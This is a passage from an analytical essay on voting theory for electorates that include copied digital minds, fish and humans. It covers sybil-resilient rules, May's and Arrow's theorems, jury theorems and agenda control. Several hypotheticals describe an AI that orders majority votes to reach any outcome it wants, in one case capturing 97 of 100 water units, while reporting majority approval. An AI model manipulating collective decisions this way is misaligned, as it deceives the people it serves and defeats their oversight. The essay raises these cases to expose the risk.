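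A designer could instead make every new mind wait before voting, as children do, but an operator who planned ahead would start the copies early. If the wait were measured in calendar time, the operator could run them very slowly, at little expense, until they qualified. If it were measured in subjective time, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would complete an 18-year wait in less than a week. A delay would also deny the vote to minds that may badly need it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that economic pressure could lead owners to erase obsolete minds very often and replace them with newer ones, so many minds might never live long enough to vote.

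The designer could also discount votes for similarity, so that 601 identical minds together count for about one vote. But the operator could get around this by giving each copy a different name, sense of humour and taste in music without changing its opinion of the river. The designer might respond by comparing only the traits that matter to the decision, and the most relevant of these is how each mind would vote. A discount based on that would apply to any group whose members agreed, including the 450 humans who put the farms first. Each vote would then count for less as more people voted the same way, which is hardly compatible with majority voting.

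### Limits on reproduction

Shulman and Bostrom think societies would limit how fast anyone could reproduce if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Those societies might require a bond large enough to cover the children's needs, or issue permits under a quota. By the same reasoning, limits on copying digital minds may be acceptable, although comparable limits on humans as they are now would violate their reproductive freedom.

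Bonds protect the welfare system better than they protect the vote. They ensure that someone pays for the new minds' upkeep, but a company that expected large profits from the data centre might be willing to pay for 601 of them. A quota limits the number of voters directly, so whoever sets it has power over the result. A quota must also be very tight to work for long. If it allows the population of digital minds to double every ten years, one mind can become 601 in about 92 years. Once the digital minds had a majority, they could vote to relax the quota.

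A limit on copying also has to apply everywhere. If one country ignored it, minds made there could demand votes on any decision that affected them, and an AI following the all-affected principle would have to count their votes or justify excluding them.

### Rights that a majority cannot remove

The designer could let digital minds outvote humans on most questions but reserve certain rights for humans, such as a share of resources or a veto over decisions that threaten their survival. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources between humans and digital minds that can turn them into well-being very efficiently. Humans could get everything, digital minds could get everything, or digital minds could get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third division is about 99.99% as good as the second. It may also be more than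 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

Majority voting is badly suited to finding this compromise. If everyone voted for their own group's interests, the majority group would take everything. The human share would therefore have to be exempt from the vote, much as a constitution protects a minority's property.

Giving this protection to humans in particular is harder to justify. One argument is that humans are entitled to a large share while they are powerful enough to demand one, but they would lose this entitlement if they lost that power. Another is that communities may legitimately favour their own members, as states do when they are more generous to citizens than to foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to defend the oppression of other humans, and that the argument from community could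 justify favouring an AI colleague over a human stranger on the other side of the world. They find it more promising to treat the protection as a practical compromise, and note that societies already support minorities whose needs are expensive, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

This seems a good enough reason to protect humans from destitution, but not to give them a veto over everything. Either protection would last only as long as somebody enforced it, and humans heavily outnumbered by faster minds could not enforce it alone.

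### Minds built to agree

For that reason, Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to uphold these protections and would design later generations to want them too. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it consents. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be obedient, even if the child grew up happy.

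Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between choosing a child's preferences and choosing a digital mind's. Parents can leave a child's inclinations to nature, but programmers may have no neutral default and so have to choose some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the ones the parents chose, while a digital mind could perhaps be built without that conflict.

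These differences make the practice easier to defend as a way of treating the new minds, but they do not make the vote fair. A builder who can make a mind want to protect humans can also make it want a data centre. In both cases the mind votes as its builder wanted, so counting 601 such votes amounts to counting the builder 601 times. Engineering considerate minds might well keep humans safe, but the support of those minds would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair. The approach would also fail to protect humans if a rival company built more minds without that concern.

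### Rules that make extra votes useless

The remedies so far try to control who votes or how much each vote counts. Researchers in social choice have also looked for counting rules under which nobody gains by voting more than once. They had internet polls in mind, where one person can open many accounts, but the mathematics also applies to an owner who makes copies of an AI.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. It satisfies participation if no voter ever benefits from not voting, and it is neutral if it treats all the options alike. With two options, a rule that meets all three conditions must toss a fair coin whenever each option has at least one supporter. If another vote for A improved A's chances, a supporter of A would gain by casting it under a false name. If it reduced them, some supporter of A would do better by not voting. Once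 A has one vote, further votes for it therefore make no difference, and the same is true of B. The rule must treat 100 votes to 1 exactly as it treats 1 to 1, and a neutral rule must settle a 1 to 1 tie with a fair coin.

*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies all the neutral rules that meet these conditions for any number of options. Each of these rules has a fixed probability of ignoring the votes and picking an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If not, the rule tosses a coin between them.

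Under the most responsive of these rules, which never ignores the votes, the 1,000 humans in the river example would give each option a one-in-three chance, because they are not unanimous about any pair. If all 1,000 instead ranked the data centre last but disagreed about the other two options, the data centre would have no chance of winning. Adding one AI system that ranked it first would raise its chance to one in three, and adding 600 copies of that system would not change it further. Copies have no effect because the rule ignores how many voters share a ranking, so it also gives a ranking held by one human the same weight as a ranking held by 999.

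Copies with identical preferences would cast identical ballots. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that no neutral rule that always names a definite winner can satisfy participation and also make duplicate ballots useless, even if it guards only against exact duplicates.

The river example shows why. If duplicates make no difference, the humans' 1,000 ballots count as just three: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A turns each ballot into one of the others, so the set of three ballots stays the same. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that the rule cannot take account of who cast which ballot, so it must choose the same winner as before. But a neutral rule must also rename the winner, and because every option has a new name, no choice of winner meets both requirements.

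Bonifacio and Fioravanti discuss an exception that applies when voters choose which items to adopt from a list and a voter's opinion of one item never depends on which others pass. Each item can then either pass with one supporter or require unanimous support. Copies gain nothing under these rules, but a designer would have to let any single voter either impose or block each item.

Charging for extra votes gives better results. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that the first vote is free and that each further vote costs a fraction *c* of what the voter would gain from winning. When both options have some support, their best rule for two options gives the leading one a probability of winning equal to

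½ + *c* × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. One more vote then improves an option's chances by at most *c*, which is no more than it costs. If *c* is 0.1, any lead of five or more votes is decisive. As the population grows, close results become rarer, and the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1.

For copied minds, though, *c* may be tiny. Suppose the data centre is worth £100 million to its owner and each copy costs £1,000 to make and run. Then *c* is 0.00001, and a lead is decisive only at 50,000 votes. The humans prefer the wild river to the data centre by 800 to 200, but that lead would give the river only a 50.6% chance of winning. To make the rule responsive, the designer would have to make copies very expensive, perhaps with a heavy tax on new voters.

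Wagman and Conitzer also consider coalitions that share the cost of extra votes, as a group of copies with a common goal might. The best rule that is proof against coalitions is much less responsive to voters' preferences. With *c* at 0.1, the wild river would win only about 64% of the time with its lead of 800 to 200. If between one third and two thirds of the population prefer one of the options, then as the population grows, this rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time.

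### Protecting the status quo

A different approach gives up neutrality and favours the status quo. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, study electorates that contain sybils, or fake and duplicate identities. They want a voting rule to have safety, which means that sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and liveness, which means that genuine voters can still change it when the sybils oppose them.

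In a vote between a proposal and the status quo, let *σ* be the proportion of all voters who are sybils. The worst case for safety is that every sybil supports the proposal. If half of the genuine voters also support it, its share of the vote is

*σ* + ½(1 − *σ*) = ½ + *σ*/2.

If a share *σ* of voters are sybils, a proposal supported by more than ½ + *σ*/2 of all voters must have the support of most genuine voters, so requiring that level of support makes the rule safe. Liveness requires that genuine voters can pass the threshold alone. Their share is 1 − *σ*, so they can do this only if sybils make up less than a third of the electorate.

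Suppose that leaving the river wild is the status quo and that the designer treats all 601 digital minds as sybils. With 1,000 genuine voters, a proposal then needs more than 1,101 votes (500 plus the number of sybils). The data centre has only 801, so the river stays wild. But the sybils are now 37.5% of the electorate, which is enough to destroy liveness. If they opposed irrigating the farms, even 1,000 unanimous humans could not get it approved. Even 150 sybils could block a clear majority, because the 650 humans who prefer the farms to the wild river would lose to the status quo if those sybils sided against them.

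Abstention makes this trade-off worse, because the people who stay at home may be the ones who would have defended the status quo. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, analyse a rule that adds imaginary votes for the status quo. If *μ* is the proportion of the whole population who are genuine voters but abstain, the rule can be both safe and live only when

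3*σ* + 2*μ* < 1,

and they prove that no other rule does better. With sybils at 10%, fewer than 35% may abstain. If those who abstain are a random sample of the genuine voters, the condition relaxes to 3*σ* + *μ* < 1, which allows almost 70%. Online votes often fall short even of this. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. An AI that inferred a ballot for everyone would avoid the problem, since nobody could abstain.

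Applying either result requires an estimate of how many voters are sybils. Shahaf and colleagues suggest examining a random sample of voters, for instance by checking their Facebook profiles. This can help find fake accounts, but it cannot show whether a digital mind is conscious. If the 601 minds are conscious and separate, they are genuine voters with their own interests, and treating them as sybils would deny them standing without an argument. The same objection applies to false-name-proof rules, which assume that the extra votes all belong to one voter.

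The protection also depends on the status quo. If the AI were already using the river to cool the data centre, digital minds that liked the arrangement would only have to block change. Under the sybil-resilient rule, 500 of them could do that even if all 1,000 humans voted for change.

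## Choosing between two options: what majority rule guarantees

Suppose the designer has settled who votes, and the AI has only two options, irrigating the farms or leaving the river wild. Majority cycles can't arise because they need at least three options, and among the 1,000 humans the farms win by 650 to 350. But the designer still needs a reason to use majority rule instead of, for example, requiring a two-thirds majority or drawing lots. The main arguments for majority rule rest on theorems, each of which depends on an assumption about the voters that is harder to defend when they are not all human.

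### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May gave an argument from fair procedure. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that always gives a result, which may be a tie, and also meets three conditions:

- **Anonymity:** if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
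- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option wins outright.

*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) sets out the full proof, which takes only a few steps. By anonymity, the outcome depends only on how many voters favour A, how many favour B and how many are indifferent. Suppose A and B have the same number of votes and the rule chooses A. If everyone switched sides, neutrality would require the rule to choose B. But the numbers would be the same as before, so it would also have to choose A. It can't do both, so equal numbers must produce a tie.

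Now suppose A leads by one vote. If one of A's supporters had been indifferent, there would have been a tie, so by positive responsiveness that supporter's vote makes A win. The same reasoning extends the result from a lead of one to a lead of two, and so on. A therefore wins whenever it has more votes than B, and by neutrality the same holds for B.

Hansen also gives rules that each break one condition and keep the others. Counting one person's ballot twice breaks anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for one of the options breaks neutrality. Declaring a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness.

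The remedies for copied minds also give up one condition each. Vote sharing gives up anonymity, because a copy's ballot counts for less than a human's. Protecting the status quo gives up neutrality, and tossing a coin unless the voters are unanimous gives up positive responsiveness. No remedy of this kind could keep all three conditions, because May's theorem shows that if every copy is a voter, only majority rule meets them, and majority rule lets 601 copies outvote 600 humans.

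Anonymity also assumes that someone can tell voters apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that social choice theorists define a voting rule for a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule for two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule for three. May's conditions compare different ballots from the same voters, not different electorates. Giving each of 601 copies a vote respects anonymity if the copies are separate beings, but violates it if they are one mind running on 601 machines, because that mind then gets 601 votes.

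Fish raise a different difficulty. 4,000 fish are clearly 4,000 animals, but a designer who gives each of them 0.056 of a vote has rejected anonymity, and so cannot use May's theorem to defend the result. Anonymity is attractive when the voters are adult humans because most people think adults should have an equal say. Anyone who doubts that a salmon should have the same say as a human will not accept anonymity, so the theorem cannot settle that dispute.

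### The chance of getting one's way

Another argument appeals to what voters want for themselves. In 1969, Douglas Rae imagined a person choosing a voting rule for her group without knowing what the group would vote on or which side she would take. She wants to get her way as often as possible, but the group may reject a proposal she supports or pass one she opposes. Requiring unanimous support lets her block anything she dislikes, but she will seldom get anything she wants. If a single supporter is enough to pass a proposal, she gets everything she wants but can block almost nothing.

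Rae argued that simple majority rule is the best compromise, and Taylor (1969) proved it mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. According to the Rae-Taylor theorem, majority rule gives every voter the best chance of getting her way if each voter is equally likely to prefer either option, independently of the others. The table shows each voter's chances in a group of five.

| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Chance that a given voter gets her way |
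|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 53% |

When three of five votes are enough, she gets her way if at least two of the other four voters agree with her, which happens 11 times in 16. Her chance falls as the group grows, to about 51.3% among 1,001 voters. Majority rule may therefore do little for any one person even if it is the best available rule.

The theorem's assumption about preferences is doubtful even for humans, who often vote in lasting blocs. It is much less plausible when the electorate includes fish and digital minds, since fish would predictably oppose draining their river. Suppose that 601 identical copies of a digital mind vote alongside 1,000 humans, whose preferences are still like coin tosses. The copies almost always get their way, because they lose only if at least 801 humans oppose them. Each human gets her way half the time, the same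 as if the group decided everything by tossing a coin.

### When some voters have more at stake

Rae's voter treats every defeat as equally bad, but real defeats vary in how much they harm the voter. Suppose an AI is considering a change that would give one unit of welfare to each of 51 voters and take ten units from each of the other 49. The change passes under simple majority rule by 51 to 49. This leaves as few voters as possible on the losing side, but total welfare falls by 439 units, because the majority gains 51 and the minority loses 490.

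If each person's votes are proportional to her stake, the change fails by 490 to 51. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved that the option with the higher total welfare always wins when votes are weighted this way, and Arrhenius extended the result to future people.

The two results seem to support different rules. By the Rae-Taylor theorem, a self-interested voter should choose simple majority rule, while weighting votes by stake serves the total interest. In the collection on the boundary problem, Katharina Berndt Rasmussen argues that Rae's own discussion offers a way to reconcile them.

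Rae conceded that a voter with a conservative bias, who thinks it twice as bad for an unwanted change to pass as for a wanted change to fail, should prefer a two-thirds rule. Berndt Rasmussen points out that this allows some defeats to matter more than others, a possibility he had earlier set aside as too hard to handle. She lets the importance of a defeat vary from one decision to the next, and counts units of stake instead of voters. The person choosing the rule then wants as many of her own units as possible to be on the winning side. By Rae's reasoning, an option should win if its supporters hold more than half of all the units. This is weighted majority rule, which gives the same result as simple majority rule when everyone has the same stake.

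This argument violates Rae's assumption that voters' preferences are independent of one another, because ten units of stake that belong to one voter always support the same option. A more direct argument reaches the same conclusion without it. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the 100 voters expects the average result, and a rule that maximises total welfare also maximises the average. In the example, she would expect to lose 4.39 units under simple majority rule, even though she would probably be on the winning side.

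Berndt Rasmussen does not claim that the argument would persuade someone who already knows her stakes. Each of the 51 voters who gain has a selfish reason to reject weighting in this decision, and only uncertainty about later decisions gives her a reason to accept it. Humans who share an electorate with fish always know that they are not fish. A designer could ask them to imagine that they might be, but would then have to specify the probability of being a fish, a human or one of 601 copies. Those probabilities depend on how many of each belong to the electorate, and on whether the copies are separate beings.

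### How often simple majorities go wrong

In the example, the minority cares ten times as much as the majority. If both sides cared equally on average, the larger side would have more at stake in total, and simple majority rule would choose the better option without anyone measuring stakes. Pivato (2014) shows that in a large population, an option that beats every rival by majority vote very likely has the highest total welfare, provided that certain plausible random processes generate people's preferences. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the strength of voters' preferences varies at random.

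These results are encouraging for ordinary decisions among many humans, where strong feelings may be spread fairly evenly between the two sides. They are much less encouraging for the river, where the fish could lose their habitat while many of the humans gain slightly cheaper food. This difference in stakes would not average out however many fish and humans voted.

Majority rule can even be worse than a coin toss for everyone, judged before they know which side they will be on. If every decision resembled the 51–49 case and chance determined who was on each side, simple majority rule would always choose the option that is worse in total. A coin toss would choose it only half the time, so everyone would expect to do better by tossing coins. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, compare rules that treat voters alike and give them no reason to vote dishonestly.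 They find that majority rule is the best of these for voters in many settings, but that other rules can be better for every voter when voters' preferences are correlated.

Weighting votes by stake avoids this problem but requires a common scale of welfare. Suppose the 49 losers are salmon and the 51 winners are humans, and each salmon loses ten times as large a share of its welfare range as each human gains. Using Rethink Priorities' median estimate of the welfare range of salmon, the change passes by 51 weighted votes to about 27, but at the upper end of the estimate's range it fails by about 251 to 51.

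### Condorcet's jury theorem

A vote can also pool what people know. Suppose the voters are asked whether irrigation would dry up the river within ten years, a question with a correct answer that none of them knows for certain. Condorcet made two assumptions about such votes. Competence means that each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and that *p* is greater than ½. Independence means that whether one voter is right tells us nothing about whether another is. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

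*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right.

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. With enough votes, the share that are correct settles close to *p*, each voter's probability of being right, which is more than half. If *p* is 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters and more than 99.9% of the time with 399.

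Voters can differ in competence, and it may be enough for their average chance of being right to exceed ½. But if they are worse than a coin toss, the majority's chance of being right falls towards 0 as voters are added.

### Voters who make the same mistakes

Now suppose that 602 identical copies of an AI system join the 399 independent voters. Each copy is also right with probability 0.6, but they always agree. The copies make up a majority of the 1,001 voters, so they decide the result, and it is right only 60% of the time. The table shows that far fewer copies can cause most of this loss of accuracy.

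| Copies added to 399 independent voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 99.9% |
| 40 | 99% |
| 80 | 80% |
| 120 | 61% |
| 602 | 60% |

With 80 copies, a sixth of the electorate, the humans can correct the copies' mistakes only about half the time. With 120, they almost never can. Even if the copies were more accurate, each right 90% of the time, the 602 would reduce the majority's reliability from more than 99.9% to 90%.

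Making the copies vote in secret and without contact would not help. Votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because the voters may have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it. AI systems from different companies may therefore share mistakes if they were trained on much the same data, and so may humans who all ask the same chatbot how to vote.

This difficulty affects purely human electorates too. Suppose everyone relies on the same forecast of the river's flow, which is sound 80% of the time. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the forecast is sound and 40% of the time when it is misleading, or 64% of the time overall. In a very large electorate, the majority is almost always right when the forecast is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its reliability approaches 80%, rather than the nearly 100% that Condorcet's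 theorem would seem to imply.

The *Jury Theorems* entry describes this as a tension between the theorem's two assumptions. To make votes independent, we have to consider separately each set of circumstances that might sway many voters at once, and in some of those circumstances most voters will be wrong. The entry rejects the idea that huge electorates are infallible but calls it more plausible that larger ones are usually more reliable. This weaker claim still supports wide participation, provided new voters bring evidence or ways of thinking that the others lack.

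Most ballots from fish would not meet the competence assumption. A fish's ballot records which option would be better for the fish, not a judgement about which is better overall or what will happen to the river. Its choice of tank could be useful evidence about what fish need, but counting 4,000 such choices as judgements about irrigation would add 4,000 votes to one side. Human ballots also fail to meet the assumption when people vote purely for their own benefit.

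Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the jury theorem as an argument for letting the public decide how AI systems should behave. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, whose work on standing appears earlier.) They think real votes almost never meet Condorcet's assumptions. Weaker versions of the theorem exist, but supporters would have to show that these fit the decision in question.

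They also observe that people who would leave such decisions to experts can use the theorem too. If 25 independent experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, much like that of the 399 ordinary voters. The best reply in favor of the public is that experts tend to share a training and a social background, so they may make the same mistakes. Whether that outweighs their greater knowledge depends on the question.

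The theorem also assumes that one of the options is correct, and Steingrüber and Baum see a possible tension here. Many people want AI systems to follow public opinion because they doubt that anyone can know which moral views are correct, or even that any are. Someone with these doubts cannot comfortably use the theorem to defend a vote on moral principles.

### The tyranny of the majority

Critics of majority rule have long worried about a tyranny of the majority, in which the larger group votes to impose severe losses on the smaller one. Suppose the AI faces ten decisions like the 51–49 case, with the same people on each side every time. Each member of the majority gains 10 units over the series, and each member of the minority loses 100. If each person's side were instead random in each vote, everyone would expect to lose about 44 units. The total net loss would be the same, but no single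 group would bear all the losses.

Weighting votes by stake would stop these changes, but many small stakes can still outweigh a few large ones. If 491 people each gained one unit and the 49 each still lost ten, the 491 would win by 491 weighted votes to 490.

Rights can protect a minority however large the majority grows. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that everyone should have a personal sphere in which their own preference decides. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two options differ only in which side a person sleeps on, so that person's preference should prevail over everyone else's. Giving one person's preference this priority is a deliberate departure from anonymity, and few people would object to it.

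The farms and the river are not private matters in this sense, because either choice affects many others. Rights would help here mainly by ruling out the worst outcomes, such as leaving somebody without drinking water. In a mixed electorate, the designer would also have to work out what the worst outcome is for each kind of being. Killing a human fairly clearly violates a right to life, but it is much less clear whether switching off a digital mind does, if its owner can restart it a year later with its memories intact.

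A supermajority rule protects minorities without listing their rights. Under a two-thirds rule, the humans' vote of 650 to 350 would fall just short, and the river would stay wild. But such a rule ignores how much anyone has at stake, so it would also block a change that gave 60 people ten units each and took one unit from each of 40 others. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* finds that supermajority rules do not reliably produce the best total in its model, although simple majority rule does. Supermajority rules also offer little protection from a majority that can copy itself. If the 51 voters were digital minds, they would need only 48 copies to outnumber the other 49 by more than two to one.

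Supermajority rules also favour the status quo, which sometimes makes sense. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent because convicting an innocent person is an especially bad mistake. Similarly, an AI could use simple majority rule but require more support for decisions that voters cannot later reverse. According to the encyclopaedia article *Majority Rule*, most disputes about bare majorities in democracies are about whether to use them at a particular stage of the political process, or whether democracy requires them at all.

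This seems a better use of supermajorities than applying them to everything. But inaction can have irreversible effects too. If the farmers would lose their land while waiting for a two-thirds majority, the higher threshold would protect the fish but harm the farmers. The designer would have to decide before the vote whether losing a farm is as irreversible as losing a river.

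## Choosing among three or more options: cycles and impossibility theorems

The 1,000 humans' preferences among the three options form a cycle: the farms (A) beat the wild river (B) by 650 to 350, the river beats the data centre (C) by 800 to 200, and the data centre beats the farms by 550 to 450. Committees and parliaments often reach a decision without noticing such a cycle, because they vote on two proposals, drop the loser and put the winner up against the next proposal. This always produces a result, but the result depends on the order in which the proposals are voted on.

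| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B: A wins | A against C: C wins | Data centre (C) |
| B against C: B wins | B against A: A wins | Farms (A) |
| C against A: C wins | C against B: B wins | Wild river (B) |

The option that enters last always wins, so an AI that sets the order chooses the winner. It can still truthfully report that a majority approved every step.

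Voters might anticipate this. In the first row, the 450 humans who put the farms first could realise that if the farms win the first vote, the data centre, which they like least, will win the second. They would do better to vote for the river in the first vote, and the river would then win both votes. But if all the voters look ahead, the three orders in the table lead to the river, the data centre and the farms respectively, so an AI that expects this can still get whichever result it wants by choosing the order.

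The same thing can happen without any vote on an agenda. An AI with a long list of options might divide the list into parts, find the best option in each part and then choose among those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Charles Plott studied such procedures in 1973, asking when the final choice is the same however the list is divided. With the humans' cycle, the final choice depends on the division. If one part contains A and B and the other contains B and C, the farms win. If one part contains A and C and the other contains B and C, the river wins.

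The order of the votes doesn't affect the result when there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one-on-one. The data centre is a Condorcet winner in the full electorate of 13,000, so it wins however the AI arranges the votes, unless voters misreport their preferences.

### Agendas that lead almost anywhere

For a real river policy, the AI would have to decide how much water to take, in which months, and who pays, and policies can vary separately on each of these dimensions. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when policies vary on two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless there is a policy that no other policy beats, which is very unlikely. His proof assumed that each voter judges policies by their distance from an ideal one. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979)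 extended the result to much more general preferences, for almost any two policies. It required only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide, even over a small region.

The path can even end at a policy that everybody thinks is worse than the starting point. Suppose three farmers share 100 units of water and each cares only about his own share. They begin with 34, 33 and 33 units. The AI proposes 35, 34 and 0, and the first two farmers vote for it. It then proposes 0, 35 and 1, which the second and third prefer. Finally it proposes 1, 0 and 2, which the first and third prefer. After three votes, each passed by two to one, the farmers have 3 units between them and the AI has the other 97.

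Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain why human chairmen seldom manage this. The person setting the agenda must know every voter's preferences. Voters must be willing to vote for changes that barely benefit them, and must judge each proposal without looking ahead to later ones. Even then, moving far from the centre of opinion can take an impractically long series of proposals that jump wildly from one side to the other. The smaller the "yolk", the more steps it takes to move away from the centre. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, which is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal policies on either side of it.

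These limits would do little to restrain an AI that infers everyone's ballot. It would already know the voters' preferences, its simulated voters would respond to even the smallest difference between options without considering later votes, and it could run a million votes in an afternoon.

Rules about the agenda offer better protection. Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally brings in the status quo last, so any new policy must beat it directly. If the river is now wild, this rules out the data centre, which loses to the river by 800 to 200. Making the AI announce the whole agenda in advance also helps. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) finds that with three or more dimensions, someone who can choose each proposal after seeing the last result can generally get her ideal policy, or very close to it. If the agenda is fixed beforehand, she can reach only policies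 near the starting point.

McKelvey's theorem therefore rules out treating majority approval of each step as a safeguard. It doesn't show that majority voting always fails to settle on a policy, or that an agenda must do harm. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) shows that where a stable policy exists, somebody can design a series of votes that leads to it from any starting point. But stability is hardly reassuring when it comes from having a majority of identical copies in the electorate, whose favourite policy nothing can beat.

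### Arrow's theorem

A designer might hope to avoid cycles by counting the ballots some other way. Arrow's theorem limits how well this can work. It concerns a fixed, finite set of voters and at least three options. Each voter ranks the options, with ties allowed, and a rule turns the ballots into a group preference. Arrow asked for five things:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
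2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks X against Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference, whatever the others want.

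No rule satisfies all five. Pairwise majority voting fails only the second.

The first condition makes sense when the designer doesn't know what voters will want. Arrow accepted that it is too strong where some preferences will never arise, for example when people dividing a pie all want the largest piece. The third condition looks hardest to deny, though Sen showed that the first and third together can conflict with letting everyone decide some personal matters for themselves, which he thought they should be able to do.

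The fourth condition is the most disputed. It implies that if some humans change their minds about the data centre, but not about how the farms compare with the river, the group's ranking of the farms against the river should stay the same. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that the other options may be relevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot, might be evidence of how they compared George W. Bush with Al Gore.

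The fifth condition, which rules out a dictator, can exclude harmless cases if the range of possible ballots is narrow. In the encyclopedia's example, a conformist named Zelig sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Two members always agree, so the majority always agrees with Zelig, and he counts as a dictator although he only follows. When every combination of ballots is possible, a dictator must prevail even if everyone else disagrees, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

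### Why the conditions conflict

The easiest proof to follow is the first one in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005). It shows that any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator. The version below uses the three river options.

If every voter ranks the wild river (B) either first or last, not tied with anything, then the group must also rank B first or last. Suppose the group put B in the middle, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C. Now suppose every voter who does not already rank C above A moves C above A. Since B is at one end of each ballot, they can do this without changing how they rank B against A or C. By independence, the group's rankings of A against B and of B against C stay the same, so it must rank A at least as high as C. But every voter now ranks C above A, so by weak Pareto the group must too, which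 is a contradiction. The same argument works with A and C reversed.

Next, suppose all the voters rank B last, so the group does too. The voters then move B from last place to first, one at a time. Once all of them have, the group must rank B first. B can never be in the middle of the group's ranking, so at some point a single voter's move takes it from the bottom to the top. She is the pivotal voter.

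She is a dictator over A and C. Suppose she ranks A over B over C, those who moved before her rank B first, those who come after her rank B last, and the other voters all rank A against C as they please. Every voter then ranks A against B as they did just before her move, when the group had B at the bottom, so the group puts A above B. Every voter ranks B against C as they did just after her move, when the group had B at the top, so the group puts B above C. The group therefore puts A above C, even if everyone else prefers C. By independence, B's position on the ballots doesn't affect how the group ranks A against C, so the group puts A above C whenever she does. The same reasoning applies if she prefers C.

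Repeating the argument with C as the option that moves shows that some voter dictates the group's ranking of A and B. This must be the same voter, because her move changed that ranking, which would be impossible if someone else dictated it. Repeating it with A shows that she also dictates the ranking of B and C, so she dictates every comparison. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow 2026) formalizes two of Geanakoplos's proofs so that a computer can check them.

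The theorem shows that no AI can turn every possible set of rankings from three or more voters into a group ranking that meets the other conditions. Asking for a winner instead of a full ranking does not help much, since a similar theorem covers rules that only pick winners. The first theorem still allows rules that use more information than rankings, give up independence, or work only for some sets of ballots. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far in concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

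Arrow's theorem also can't be used to decide who should vote. It takes the voters as given, and its proof works equally well for humans, for humans and fish, or for 601 copies of one AI.

### Voters who gain by misreporting

Arrow's theorem takes the ballots as given. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that voters will sometimes have a reason to misreport their rankings. Their theorem covers any rule that accepts every possible ranking, always names one winner, and has at least three options that could each win on some set of ballots. If no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always one particular voter's favourite among the options that can win.

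Under the Borda count, a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misstating her ranking. Suppose three people rank the farms, the river, the data centre and a new dam, and each person's first choice gets four points, the second three, the third two and the last one. The first person ranks them in that order. The other two put the river first, then the farms, the data centre and the dam. The river wins with 11 points to the farms' 10. If the first person instead ranks the river last, it falls to 9 points and the farms win. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his method was for honest people. Two medieval advocates of similar methods, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first swear an oath and strip themselves of all sins.

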